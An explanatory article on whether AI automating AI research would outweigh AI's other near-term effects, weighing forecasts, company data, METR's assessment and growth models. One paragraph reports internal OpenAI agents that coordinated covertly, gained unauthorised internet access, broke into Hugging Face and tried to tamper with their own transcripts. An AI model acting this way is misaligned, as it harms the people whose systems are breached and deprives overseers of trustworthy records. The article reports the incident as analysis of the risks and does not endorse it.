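# Whether AI-driven acceleration of research would outweigh AI's other effects on society in the near term

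## What the claim says and how one effect could outweigh another

AI-driven acceleration of research is the speed-up in scientific and technical progress that would follow if artificial intelligence (AI) systems took over research work from people. The most discussed case is research on AI itself. A system that can design, build and test better AI systems helps create its successor, which contributes more to the next one, and progress might speed up with each round. Some researchers and company heads expect this speed-up to matter more, within a few years, than all of AI's other effects on jobs, economic growth, politics and daily life. Others expect the ordinary use of AI across the economy to come first and matter more, or expect the speed-up to stay slow or narrow.

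AI systems have already begun to take over some AI research and development (R&D) work from people. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself* (2026). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a second Anthropic series, in which the share of the company's R&D work that AI systems carried out on their own, with only broad human oversight, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Neither figure measures how much faster AI improves, and Anthropic concedes that counting lines of code rewards quantity over quality. Full automation of AI research, the point at which human researchers add nothing of value, has not yet been reached. In June 2026 Anthropic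 reported that Claude remained well behind people at choosing which goals to pursue.

### Where AI progress comes from

A modern AI system is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it by running it on data and gradually changing the numbers to improve its outputs. Its capability depends on computing power ("compute"), algorithms and data.

Compute comes from specialised chips in data centres. A developer divides it among final training runs, serving users, and testing research ideas, which uses what is called experimental compute. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an introduction from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that computing power at the leading companies is growing by a factor of three to four each year.

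An AI system's algorithms are its structure, its training procedure and the code that runs both. Better algorithms reach the same ability with less compute, and researchers call this algorithmic efficiency. 80,000 Hours estimates that the number of AI models a fixed stock of chips can run has more than tripled each year for five years. Forecasters often multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency, as in the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, and call the product effective compute. If a company's chips and its algorithmic efficiency both triple in a year, its effective compute grows ninefold. If the supply of new chips then stopped, its algorithmic efficiency would have to grow ninefold a year to keep the same pace. An acceleration that relies on software alone therefore has to make up for the missing chips before it can exceed that pace.

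AI models were once trained mostly on internet text and examples written by experts. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. Developers have turned to model-generated data, which works well where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Computers can also check much of AI research, such as whether a change to a training program makes it run faster, but they can't check most work in biology this way.

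Better software can be used in the research process almost at once, whereas better chips need new factories, which take years to build. This difference is why the software feedback loop attracts interest. In this loop, better AI does more and better AI research, which yields better AI without new chips. Chan and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" for an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of progress into months or less. Progress does not have to become infinite or keep accelerating to meet this definition. A single jump to ten times the old speed of research would qualify if it lasted, because a year's worth of advances would then take about five weeks. Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger condition, in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stop growing.

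"Near term" here means the years just before full automation of AI research and the first few after it, so its dates depend on when that automation is expected. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026, quoted by Lockwood) that AI might be only one or two years from autonomously building its next generation. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI systems complete months-long AI research projects by the middle of 2028. On dates like these, the near term runs into the early 2030s.

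### The chain of premises

The claim that acceleration will outweigh everything else rests on six premises.

1. AI systems take over AI research early, before they can do most other work. Chan and colleagues give reasons to expect this: the work is mainly digital, success is often easy to measure, the prize for the first company to automate it is large, and AI companies know their own workflows better than anyone else's.
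2. Automated research speeds itself up. Once systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, Chan and colleagues calculate, one leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, where such companies now employ thousands.
3. No limit inside the research process stops the speed-up soon. The candidates include ideas that get harder to find, shortages of experimental compute or data, tasks that resist automation, and training runs that take months.
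4. The gains reach other fields. Skill at AI research and similar easily checked tasks, which are narrow capabilities, turns into broad capabilities: skill at the varied work of the wider economy.
5. The result outweighs AI's other effects.
6. Nothing outside the process intervenes, whether a law, a war, a cut in chip supply or a decision by the companies themselves.

A chain like this is less likely to hold than it seems. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, granted the ones before it, should give the whole chain about 26%. But this lowers the probability of the full claim more than that of its parts. If the first premise fails, AI research may still accelerate, but after machines have taken over much ordinary work. If the speed-up reaches a limit after compressing three years of progress into one, the third premise has partly failed, but the consequences might still be large.

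The fourth premise deserves more attention than the phrase "intelligence explosion" suggests, because it links progress in the laboratory to effects on society. Chan and colleagues, who take the possibility of an explosion seriously, accept that AI could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and hacking long before it does so generally. They add that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for unusual materials and regulation all take time.

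### From Good to the dispute of 2025

The argument began in 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". Good also thought it more probable than not that the machine would arrive within the twentieth century, and that the explosion would "transform society in an unimaginable way", according to organism.earth's collection of his quotations. The machine did not arrive by then, and Good gave no argument for the step from explosion to transformed society, which people still dispute. *Technological Singularity*, by the novelist and mathematician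 Vernor Vinge, quotes Good's sentence about the last invention with its proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

In Good's account, the process could start only once a machine surpassed everyone at everything. Later writers dropped that threshold and asked about rates of improvement. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treated the process as reinvestment, in which a mind puts cognitive work into improving cognition and the outcome depends on how much improvement that work yields. Evidence could help answer that question, at least in principle.

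In a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted a "slow takeoff", where "takeoff" means the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. He expected a complete four-year period in which world output doubled before the first one-year period in which it did. Even a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year. He reasoned that a cruder version of a powerful machine is easier to build and has much of the same effect, so weaker AI would already have transformed the world before the strongest systems arrived. People who expected a fast takeoff thought the weaker systems would be far less useful. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI's future partly through historical comparison, checked whether past doublings of world output had always followed this gradual pattern. It found two apparent exceptions, one of them in the fourth millennium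 BC, for which any estimate of world output is largely guesswork.

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff measures economic output, but AI could change who holds power, or escape human control, before it has any effect on growth statistics. A takeoff could therefore count as slow by this test even if the decisive event happened early.

From 2024 the heads of the leading AI companies made scientific research central to their public hopes for AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and wrote at length about what they might discover in biology and neuroscience. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025) and elsewhere that AI might lead to cures for all diseases and new energy sources.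 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that science would probably move much faster and that "this impact of AGI may surpass everything else". Altman used AGI (artificial general intelligence), a loosely defined term, to mean systems that can tackle complex problems at human level in many fields.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett objected in March 2025, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They granted that a technology that automated all R&D and nothing else would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. But they denied that research would be AI's most valuable use, arguing that research has contributed a modest share of past growth and that automating it would require skills broad enough to automate most other jobs too.

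That exchange mixed two claims. The statements that Erdil and Barnett quoted concern research in general, on cancer or fusion as much as on AI. The narrower claim is that AI will speed up research on AI itself, and Amodei's essay is lukewarm about it. A footnote predicts that AI will probably help to create more powerful AI but that the effect "will be smaller than you might imagine", because factors other than intelligence will determine the rate of progress. In Fortune (2026), Hassabis placed a "new golden era of discovery" ten to fifteen years away, largely beyond the near term. The plainest endorsement of the narrower claim came from Altman, who wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that perhaps nothing about advanced AI is as significant as its use for faster AI research. Chan and colleagues went about as far in 2026, writing that a software-driven explosion, if it happens, could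 be the most consequential technological development in history.

### Four senses of "dominate"

"Most significant", "surpass everything else" and "most consequential" sound alike. They can mean at least four things.

An effect may dominate by contributing most to economic output. The natural test is to remove it and see how much output disappears, but the result is hard to interpret when two causes multiply each other. Suppose that the value of AI to the economy equals its ability times its use, both starting at 1. Better research raises ability tenfold, while diffusion, the spread of AI into actual use by firms, governments and people, raises use tenfold. Value rises from 1 to 100, a gain of 99. Either change alone would have produced a gain of 9. The remaining 81 exists only because both happened, and no bookkeeping rule can determine which of them to credit for it. Much of the disagreement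 over research and ordinary automation is about this joint gain. When a firm uses a highly capable AI accountant, for example, one side attributes the gain to research and the other to the automation of accountancy.

An effect may also dominate by arriving first. In *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, the Oxford research institute Forethought argues that order matters because early changes alter who has power and what tools people have when later ones arrive. It sketches three paths. In the "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off a rapid intelligence explosion in a world much like today's. In the "turbocharged economy", AI agents first drive growth across many sectors, enriching some people and putting many others out of work, and an intelligence explosion starts later. In "epistemics first", AI becomes part of how people find information,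 make decisions and coordinate. Forethought thinks the silent path receives too much attention, partly because it is easier to picture, but calls its own views on the likely order tentative.

In a third sense, the dominant effect is the one the others depend on. Without it they would shrink or vanish, even if it is small when measured on its own. In a fourth sense, the dominant effect is the one with the highest stakes, because it could do the most good or harm or would be the hardest to reverse. Chan and colleagues rely mainly on this fourth sense, citing the loss of human control over AI systems and the collapse of checks on power within and between states.

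Familiar technologies show how far these senses diverge. Altman suggested that AI may resemble the transistor, which spread through nearly all of the economy while few people thought about transistor companies. Computers, phones and modern cars all depend on transistors, yet the firms that make transistors account for a small part of world output. Nuclear weapons add almost nothing to output, and doctors were treating patients with radium decades before anyone built a bomb, but the weapons still have higher stakes than any other use of nuclear physics. By Forethought's count, chatbots reached about a billion weekly users within roughly three years of ChatGPT's launch. They are therefore among the first of AI's effects to arrive, but that doesn't show which effect will be largest.

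A single forecast can meet one sense of "outweigh" but not another. 80,000 Hours describes a camp that expects "faster" takeoffs, in which the software loop runs for three to twelve months before chip factories, robots and general productivity become the main drivers of growth. Everything later depends on the software loop, but factories produce most of the output. The "slower" camp expects chips and robots to lead from the start, over five to twenty years. The first camp fears a sudden loss of control or concentration of power, while the second fears a gradual disempowerment of people. The two camps might agree on where most of the world's output will come from in 2045 and still disagree about what deserves attention in 2027.

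### Two imagined worlds

The compute-centric slides distinguish how quickly AI's abilities grow from how quickly its impact on the world grows. The two usually rise together, so it helps to consider a case where only one rises.

In the first scenario, AI ability stays at its December 2026 level while use spreads for five years. Anthropic thinks such a stall is unlikely but expects major changes even if it happens. In the first weeks of its Project Glasswing, a single model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, enough to shift the bottleneck in cyber defence from finding flaws to patching them. Anthropic also expects that a company of 100 people will increasingly be able to do the work of one with 1,000. Anthropic sells the product, however, and this forecast describes what some companies could do, not what the average one will manage. If even a fraction of that gain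 spread across the economy, it would reshape office work within the five years.

In this scenario, ordinary use of AI has the larger effect on output by definition, and it comes first because no other effect arrives. It is less clear whether ordinary use depends on AI-accelerated research, since AI helped to build the systems whose ability then stopped growing. How much it helped is uncertain. 80,000 Hours put the productivity gain for researchers at leading AI companies at perhaps 3–30%. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated about four times as much output as without AI, a number that Anthropic considers somewhat too high. Even the larger figure applies only to the last stretch of a long history of human research and growing compute. The stakes would remain serious, including automated hacking and mass layoffs, but Anthropic judges that this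 future would give governments and societies the most time to adapt.

Research would also speed up a good deal in the stalled world, because biologists and chemists would go on finding uses for the models they had. Some of what Hassabis and Amodei hope for could therefore happen without a software feedback loop. The claim that faster AI progress will outweigh AI's other effects should be judged against this world, with its five years of spreading use, which is a much higher bar than a world without AI.

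In the reverse case, AI research speeds up tenfold but its products stay inside the laboratories. If algorithmic efficiency had been tripling every year, ten years of progress in one would multiply it by 3 to the tenth power, or about 59,000. Assuming no limit intervened, the same chips could then run about 59,000 times as many copies of a system of given ability. Shops, hospitals and elections would carry on with the AI they already had, and the speed-up would add almost nothing to economic output beyond the laboratories' own spending on chips and electricity.

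This is more extreme than anything Anthropic forecasts, though one of Anthropic's scenarios partly resembles it. In that scenario, AI systems build their own successors while most people's lives still change only as fast as the slowest steps allow. More intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or bring an election forward. New products still reach the public, but slowly. Withholding them all would be hard to sustain for commercial reasons alone, since a company that releases nothing new gives up much of the revenue that pays for its chips.

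AI systems could have serious effects on society even if their developers never release them. Chan and colleagues describe how a group with secret access to the strongest systems could threaten existing institutions, for instance by targeted persuasion of key decision-makers, and how the prospect of one state gaining a decisive lead could push rivals towards pre-emptive action. Internal systems can also escape the limits set for them. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, the company had given roughly 1,200 internal AI agents hacking tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without authorisation, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get private information, and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. OpenAI had not released these agents to anyone, and they were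 far weaker than anything a tenfold acceleration would produce.

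## Whether AI research will be automated before most other work

The first premise is that AI systems will take over AI research before they can do most other work. How plausible this is depends heavily on which other work is considered. Automating nursing or plumbing would also take capable robots, so AI research could easily be automated before those jobs. It is less clear that AI research would be automated before the work of accountants, lawyers, programmers outside the AI industry and everyone else who works mainly at a computer.

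### The case for research first

Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be automated early, partly because it is digital and its results are easy to measure. An agent, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, can write a training program, run it and read the results without any physical work. Many experiments produce a number, such as the trained model's error rate, so developers can score an agent's work with little effort and use the scores to train the next agent.

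Mistakes also do less harm in research than in many other kinds of work. A researcher may have an excellent year even if nine in ten ideas fail, because a failed experiment wastes little more than time and compute. A surgeon who failed that often would seriously harm many patients. AI systems that are often brilliant but sometimes badly wrong should therefore become useful in research sooner than in work where reliability matters most.

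Pay and regulation are also reasons to expect AI research to be automated before most other work. The first systems able to replace a skilled professional may be expensive to run, but AI companies pay their researchers enough to make even an expensive substitute worthwhile. AI research also requires no licence, whereas many countries allow only licensed people to do some medical and legal work.

AI companies know AI research better than anyone, have records of their past experiments, and can use a new system internally on the day it works. An insurer has to buy the system, check it and reorganise around it. Even if AI became able to do AI research and insurance work on the same day, AI companies would probably automate first.

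These reasons explain why AI research would be easy to start automating. They apply less to the hardest parts of the job, which AI systems would have to master before human researchers had nothing useful to add.

### From medical scientists to AI researchers

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett reached the opposite conclusion in a March 2025 article for Epoch AI. They took 14 tasks of medical scientists from O\*NET, a US database of occupations, and judged which ones a system could do by abstract reasoning alone, meaning purely linguistic, logical or mathematical ability, including writing reports and code. Only six qualified: standardising drug dosages, teaching, writing articles, applying for grants and two kinds of advisory work. Just one of these was among the five most important tasks, and the most important task was handling toxic materials safely.

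Erdil and Barnett then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and found a similar pattern. They concluded that AI would automate a large share of ordinary jobs, across many industries, before it could fully automate research. They also expected AI companies to earn more from agents that do standard office work than from systems that help scientists.

Much of the count does not apply to AI research, because most of the eight tasks that failed involve tissue samples, laboratory instruments, toxic substances or the study of living bodies, and AI researchers deal with none of these. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the work of a leading AI company's researchers into more than sixty tasks, from deciding what to work on, through building and running experiments, to communicating the results. Nearly all of them are done on a computer, and the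 closest to manual work is keeping large clusters of chips in working order. O\*NET has its own entry for computer and information research scientists, but the tasks in it are too vague to settle the matter. For example, one is to analyse problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software.

Another part of Erdil and Barnett's argument holds up better. They said researchers must not only reason but also operate software, coordinate with other people and keep a complex project on course for a long time. AI research requires all of these skills. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, who compiled the list of sixty tasks, contrast adjusting a small language model with running five projects at once, across a million lines of code, without a clear criterion of success.

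Agents have become much better at operating software since March 2025, so they can now do more than "abstract reasoning alone". But the skills they still lack are general. A system that could run a months-long research project from vague instructions, and notice when the project was failing, could probably also run an audit or a marketing campaign. This suggests that AI will master most office work at about the same time as AI research, though it does not show that office work will come first.

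### How much of the work AI systems do now

Anthropic's figures were more than 80% of new code and 26% of R&D work, and OpenAI has published its own account. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days.

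By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of an agent's running time, for every workday of human labour. Until June, agents had run for fewer total hours than humans worked. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, consumed more than $600 of AI output a day at the company's public prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile consumed more than $7,000. These figures measure effort and don't show how much the agents achieved.

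People still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Each active experimenter ran more experiments in August than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company notes that its compute had also grown significantly.

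### Why a share of code is not a share of research

Anthropic divides the work of building a leading model into engineering, which covers writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training, and research, which involves deciding what to pursue. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code. If AI did all of the coding instantly, the researcher could finish at most twice as many projects, because the rest of each project would take as long as before. If coding took a quarter of the week, the limit would be 1.33 times as many.

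AI's share of code can also be high because AI writes code that people would not otherwise have written. If AI writes 80% of a team's lines, the team may have handed over four-fifths of its old coding, or it may write as much as before while AI adds four lines for each of its own. In October 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to generate large amounts of low-value code.

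The volume of code is a little more informative. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, calculated that if each line were as good as before, coding agents alone would have more than doubled a researcher's effective output under every standard economic model he tried. Kwa says this is his personal opinion and that some colleagues disagree, and much of it depends on the assumption about quality.

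Asking people how much AI helps them has its own problems. In a METR (2026) survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported that AI tools had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2 and their speed by a factor of 3. METR's staff reported the smallest increases in value of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier findings that people misjudge how much AI helps them. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's internal survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, citing the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing.

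A controlled trial would avoid these biases by making developers do a random half of their tasks without AI. But when METR (2026) tried to continue such a study, 30–50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The study was therefore most likely to be missing the tasks on which AI helps most.

### Anthropic's doubled pace

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March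 2024 and October 2025. On the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, the models were gaining points 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8).

Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

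In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) gave a rough estimate of how much faster researchers must be working for AI to have doubled the pace. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. To double the total to four while training compute still contributes one, efficiency must contribute three, so it must grow three times as fast as before. If efficiency had supplied two-thirds of the old growth, it would have to grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

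Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and experimental compute. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times compute. If experimental compute stays on its old trend, doubling the rate of discovery requires four times the labour, and tripling it requires nine times. Faster discovery also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the labour required rises as the acceleration continues. Cotra therefore estimates today's labour multiplier at about ten, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a similar speed-up of about 12 times.

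Other estimates of how faster labour translates into overall progress give very different numbers. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt guessed that a fivefold speedup in labour would be enough to double overall progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it then observed, or about a 40-fold gain if its staff were right that they had become four times as productive.

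In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes the assumption about experimental compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not faster growth in experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In Cotra's formula, twice the expected experimental compute would cut the required speed-up of labour from 9 to 4.5.

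Karthik Tadepalli also cites a survey in which OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the newest models instead of GPT 5.2. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply a labour speed-up of only about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress 10–12% faster. He expects the true gain to be somewhat higher. These estimates exclude any speed-up from GPT 5.2 itself.

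These figures describe very different stages of automation. A researcher who works ten times as fast spends a tenth as long on each project, so AI has taken over nearly all the work, while one who works 1.3 times as fast still spends about 77% as long. AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic, but the public evidence does not show whether the speedup is closer to 1.3 times or ten times.

### Tests of open-ended research

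METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Outside experimenters have tried to test models on less well-specified ones, but these tests can mislead if a model has already learned the answer from its training data or can look it up online.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoided this problem by using two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but that were not yet public. One examined the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other sought a way to detect when a model's input no longer resembles its training data. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 in model credits, further credits for experiments, and web access. The papers' original authors graded the agents' results on the conference's six-point scale,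 giving one a 2 ("reject") and the other a 1 ("strong reject").

The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents also proposed hypotheses much like the ones the human authors had started with.

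Both agents lacked judgment. One planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both dropped ambitious ideas after tests on small or artificial datasets, then presented these weak negative results as findings. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent.

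Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, but developers have since released stronger models. Contrary evidence includes work cited by Chan and colleagues in which AI systems were, in some situations, better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed.

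Blind peer review has also produced more favourable results. In 2025 the developers of the AI Scientist-v2 system submitted three AI-generated papers to a workshop at ICLR, another AI conference, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. This is weak evidence, as Kirgis and colleagues argue. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the review were repeated. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

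Agents do best when they can try many small changes and keep those that raise a score. Prime Intellect, an AI company, tested several models on research of this kind without internet access. The models differed greatly in how they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results, but none produced a fundamentally new method. The winning combinations all resembled published techniques.

How much this weakness matters depends on where AI progress comes from. If most progress comes from thousands of small, measurable improvements, a company can automate most of its useful research with agents that have poor judgment. If progress depends on occasional new ideas, people will remain essential for longer. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much leading companies rely on open-ended work. Kapoor and Narayanan, two members of the team, argue in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*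 (2026) that if hard bottlenecks remain, even making the parts suited to AI a hundred times faster would speed up the whole process only slightly.

These failures also do not show that other office jobs will be automated first, because weak judgment may be delaying the automation of many professions at once. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

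### Which milestone, and when

Forecasters who name similar dates often mean different events. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a series of milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next milestone, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), is the "Superhuman AI Researcher", reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without any AI. This falls short of full automation, because people working alongside the AI might still add something. Another milestone, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

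Others use looser terms. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 at 60% (*Automating AI Research*, Import AI, 2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave his own dates in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Two weeks later he interviewed Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

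| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, in Import AI | May | Automated AI research | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI | September | An automated AI researcher working under human supervision | Company goal: March 2028 |
| Cotra | November | Superintelligence, if the acceleration compounds | Within a year, by naive extrapolation |
| Lifland and colleagues | November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
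| Lifland and colleagues | November | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | November | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | A couple of years away, possibly a couple of months |
| Patel | November | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, interviewed by Patel | November | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
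| Erdil, interviewed by Patel | November | A software feedback loop that yields, for example, ten years of progress in six months | 10–20% within three years |
| Erdil, interviewed by Patel | November | "Full automation" | Median date 2040 |

Greenblatt's April essay made a conditional claim. Its full title continues "I would radically shorten my timelines", and he doubted that the condition held. Cotra also uses a milestone based on speed, taken from Anthropic's safety policy. The policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which means progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause. Cotra believes that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. A company could cross it while its human researchers remained indispensable.

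The November forecasts are not fully independent. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest reason for their new dates, and Cotra and Patel also rely on it. Before the report, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance of the 1.7-times AI-driven speed-up that the group now infers for November 2026. The group's simple extrapolations put the Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and its full model, restricted to paths that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027. All these dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If METR overestimated AI's share of the acceleration, most of them would move later together.

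On the AI Futures Project's dates, AI research would be automated first, but possibly only months before other office work. Few firms could reorganise in that time, so AI companies would be using automated researchers while most offices still ran largely as before. Patel's dates allow a gap of a few years.

Tadepalli points out that METR measured progress only towards automating AI research. Systems that excel at AI research may still need data from other fields before they can do other work, and collecting that data could take a long time. If he is right, AI research could be automated well before accountancy or law, but the resulting acceleration of research would also affect those professions less.

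## Whether automated AI research would keep speeding up

AI research would go faster if AI systems took it over from people, but the new pace might not last. Better systems add to the research workforce, which raises the pace, but the remaining improvements become harder to find, which lowers it. Research keeps accelerating only if the first effect is stronger. Most numerical forecasts compare the two effects using a model that economists built to explain growth in the whole economy.

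### The standard model

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995. Toby Ord of Oxford University, who examines its use for AI in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), writes its central equation as

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

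The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make discoveries only 1.4 times as fast, because they repeat one another's work or wait for one another's results.

The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage shrinks. A team that once raised efficiency by 10% a year would raise it by only 5% a year once efficiency had doubled.

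With a fixed number of human researchers and β above zero, percentage growth therefore slows. Companies have avoided this by hiring more researchers and buying more chips. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have also needed more and more research labour to maintain a constant rate of progress.

Full automation changes what L stands for. The amount of AI labour equals the compute that runs it, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which it runs. If a company's chips can run a million AI researchers and efficiency doubles, the same chips can run two million. Replacing L with C · A gives

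dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β). With compute fixed, this rate rises as efficiency rises if λ is larger than β, which means that the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, exceed 1. If r is 1, the rate stays constant, and if r is below 1, it falls.

When research effort grows steadily, the ratio r is also the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. Under full automation, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce. If r is above 1, each doubling of the workforce then produces more than one further doubling of efficiency, so progress speeds up.

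Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β in the last equation. The threshold is still 1, but the two quantities usually have different values. For example, if λ is 1 and β is 0.5, the ratio λ/β is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.5.

The model treats an improvement in AI as equivalent to adding more copies of it. This is reasonable when the improvement lets the same chips run more copies. When it makes each copy more capable, Chan and colleagues have to assume that a copy's contribution grows in proportion to its capability, so that one better researcher equals several ordinary ones, which they call potentially questionable. Ord describes the result as a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as a rough lower bound, because the systems could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that was a better use of their time.

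### How quickly the pace would change

Suppose compute is fixed, efficiency triples in a year at the starting pace, and β is 1. After t years, the pace of progress is 1 / (1 − 1.1 · (r − 1) · t) times what it was at the start, where 1.1 is the natural logarithm of 3. The table gives results for three values of r.

| r | Change in pace | Time taken if β = 1 | Rise in efficiency by then | Time taken if λ = 1 |
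|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Ten times as fast | 1.6 years | 100-fold | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | Ten times as fast | 4.1 years | 100,000-fold | 4.9 years |
| 0.7 | Half as fast | 3.0 years | 10-fold | 2.1 years |

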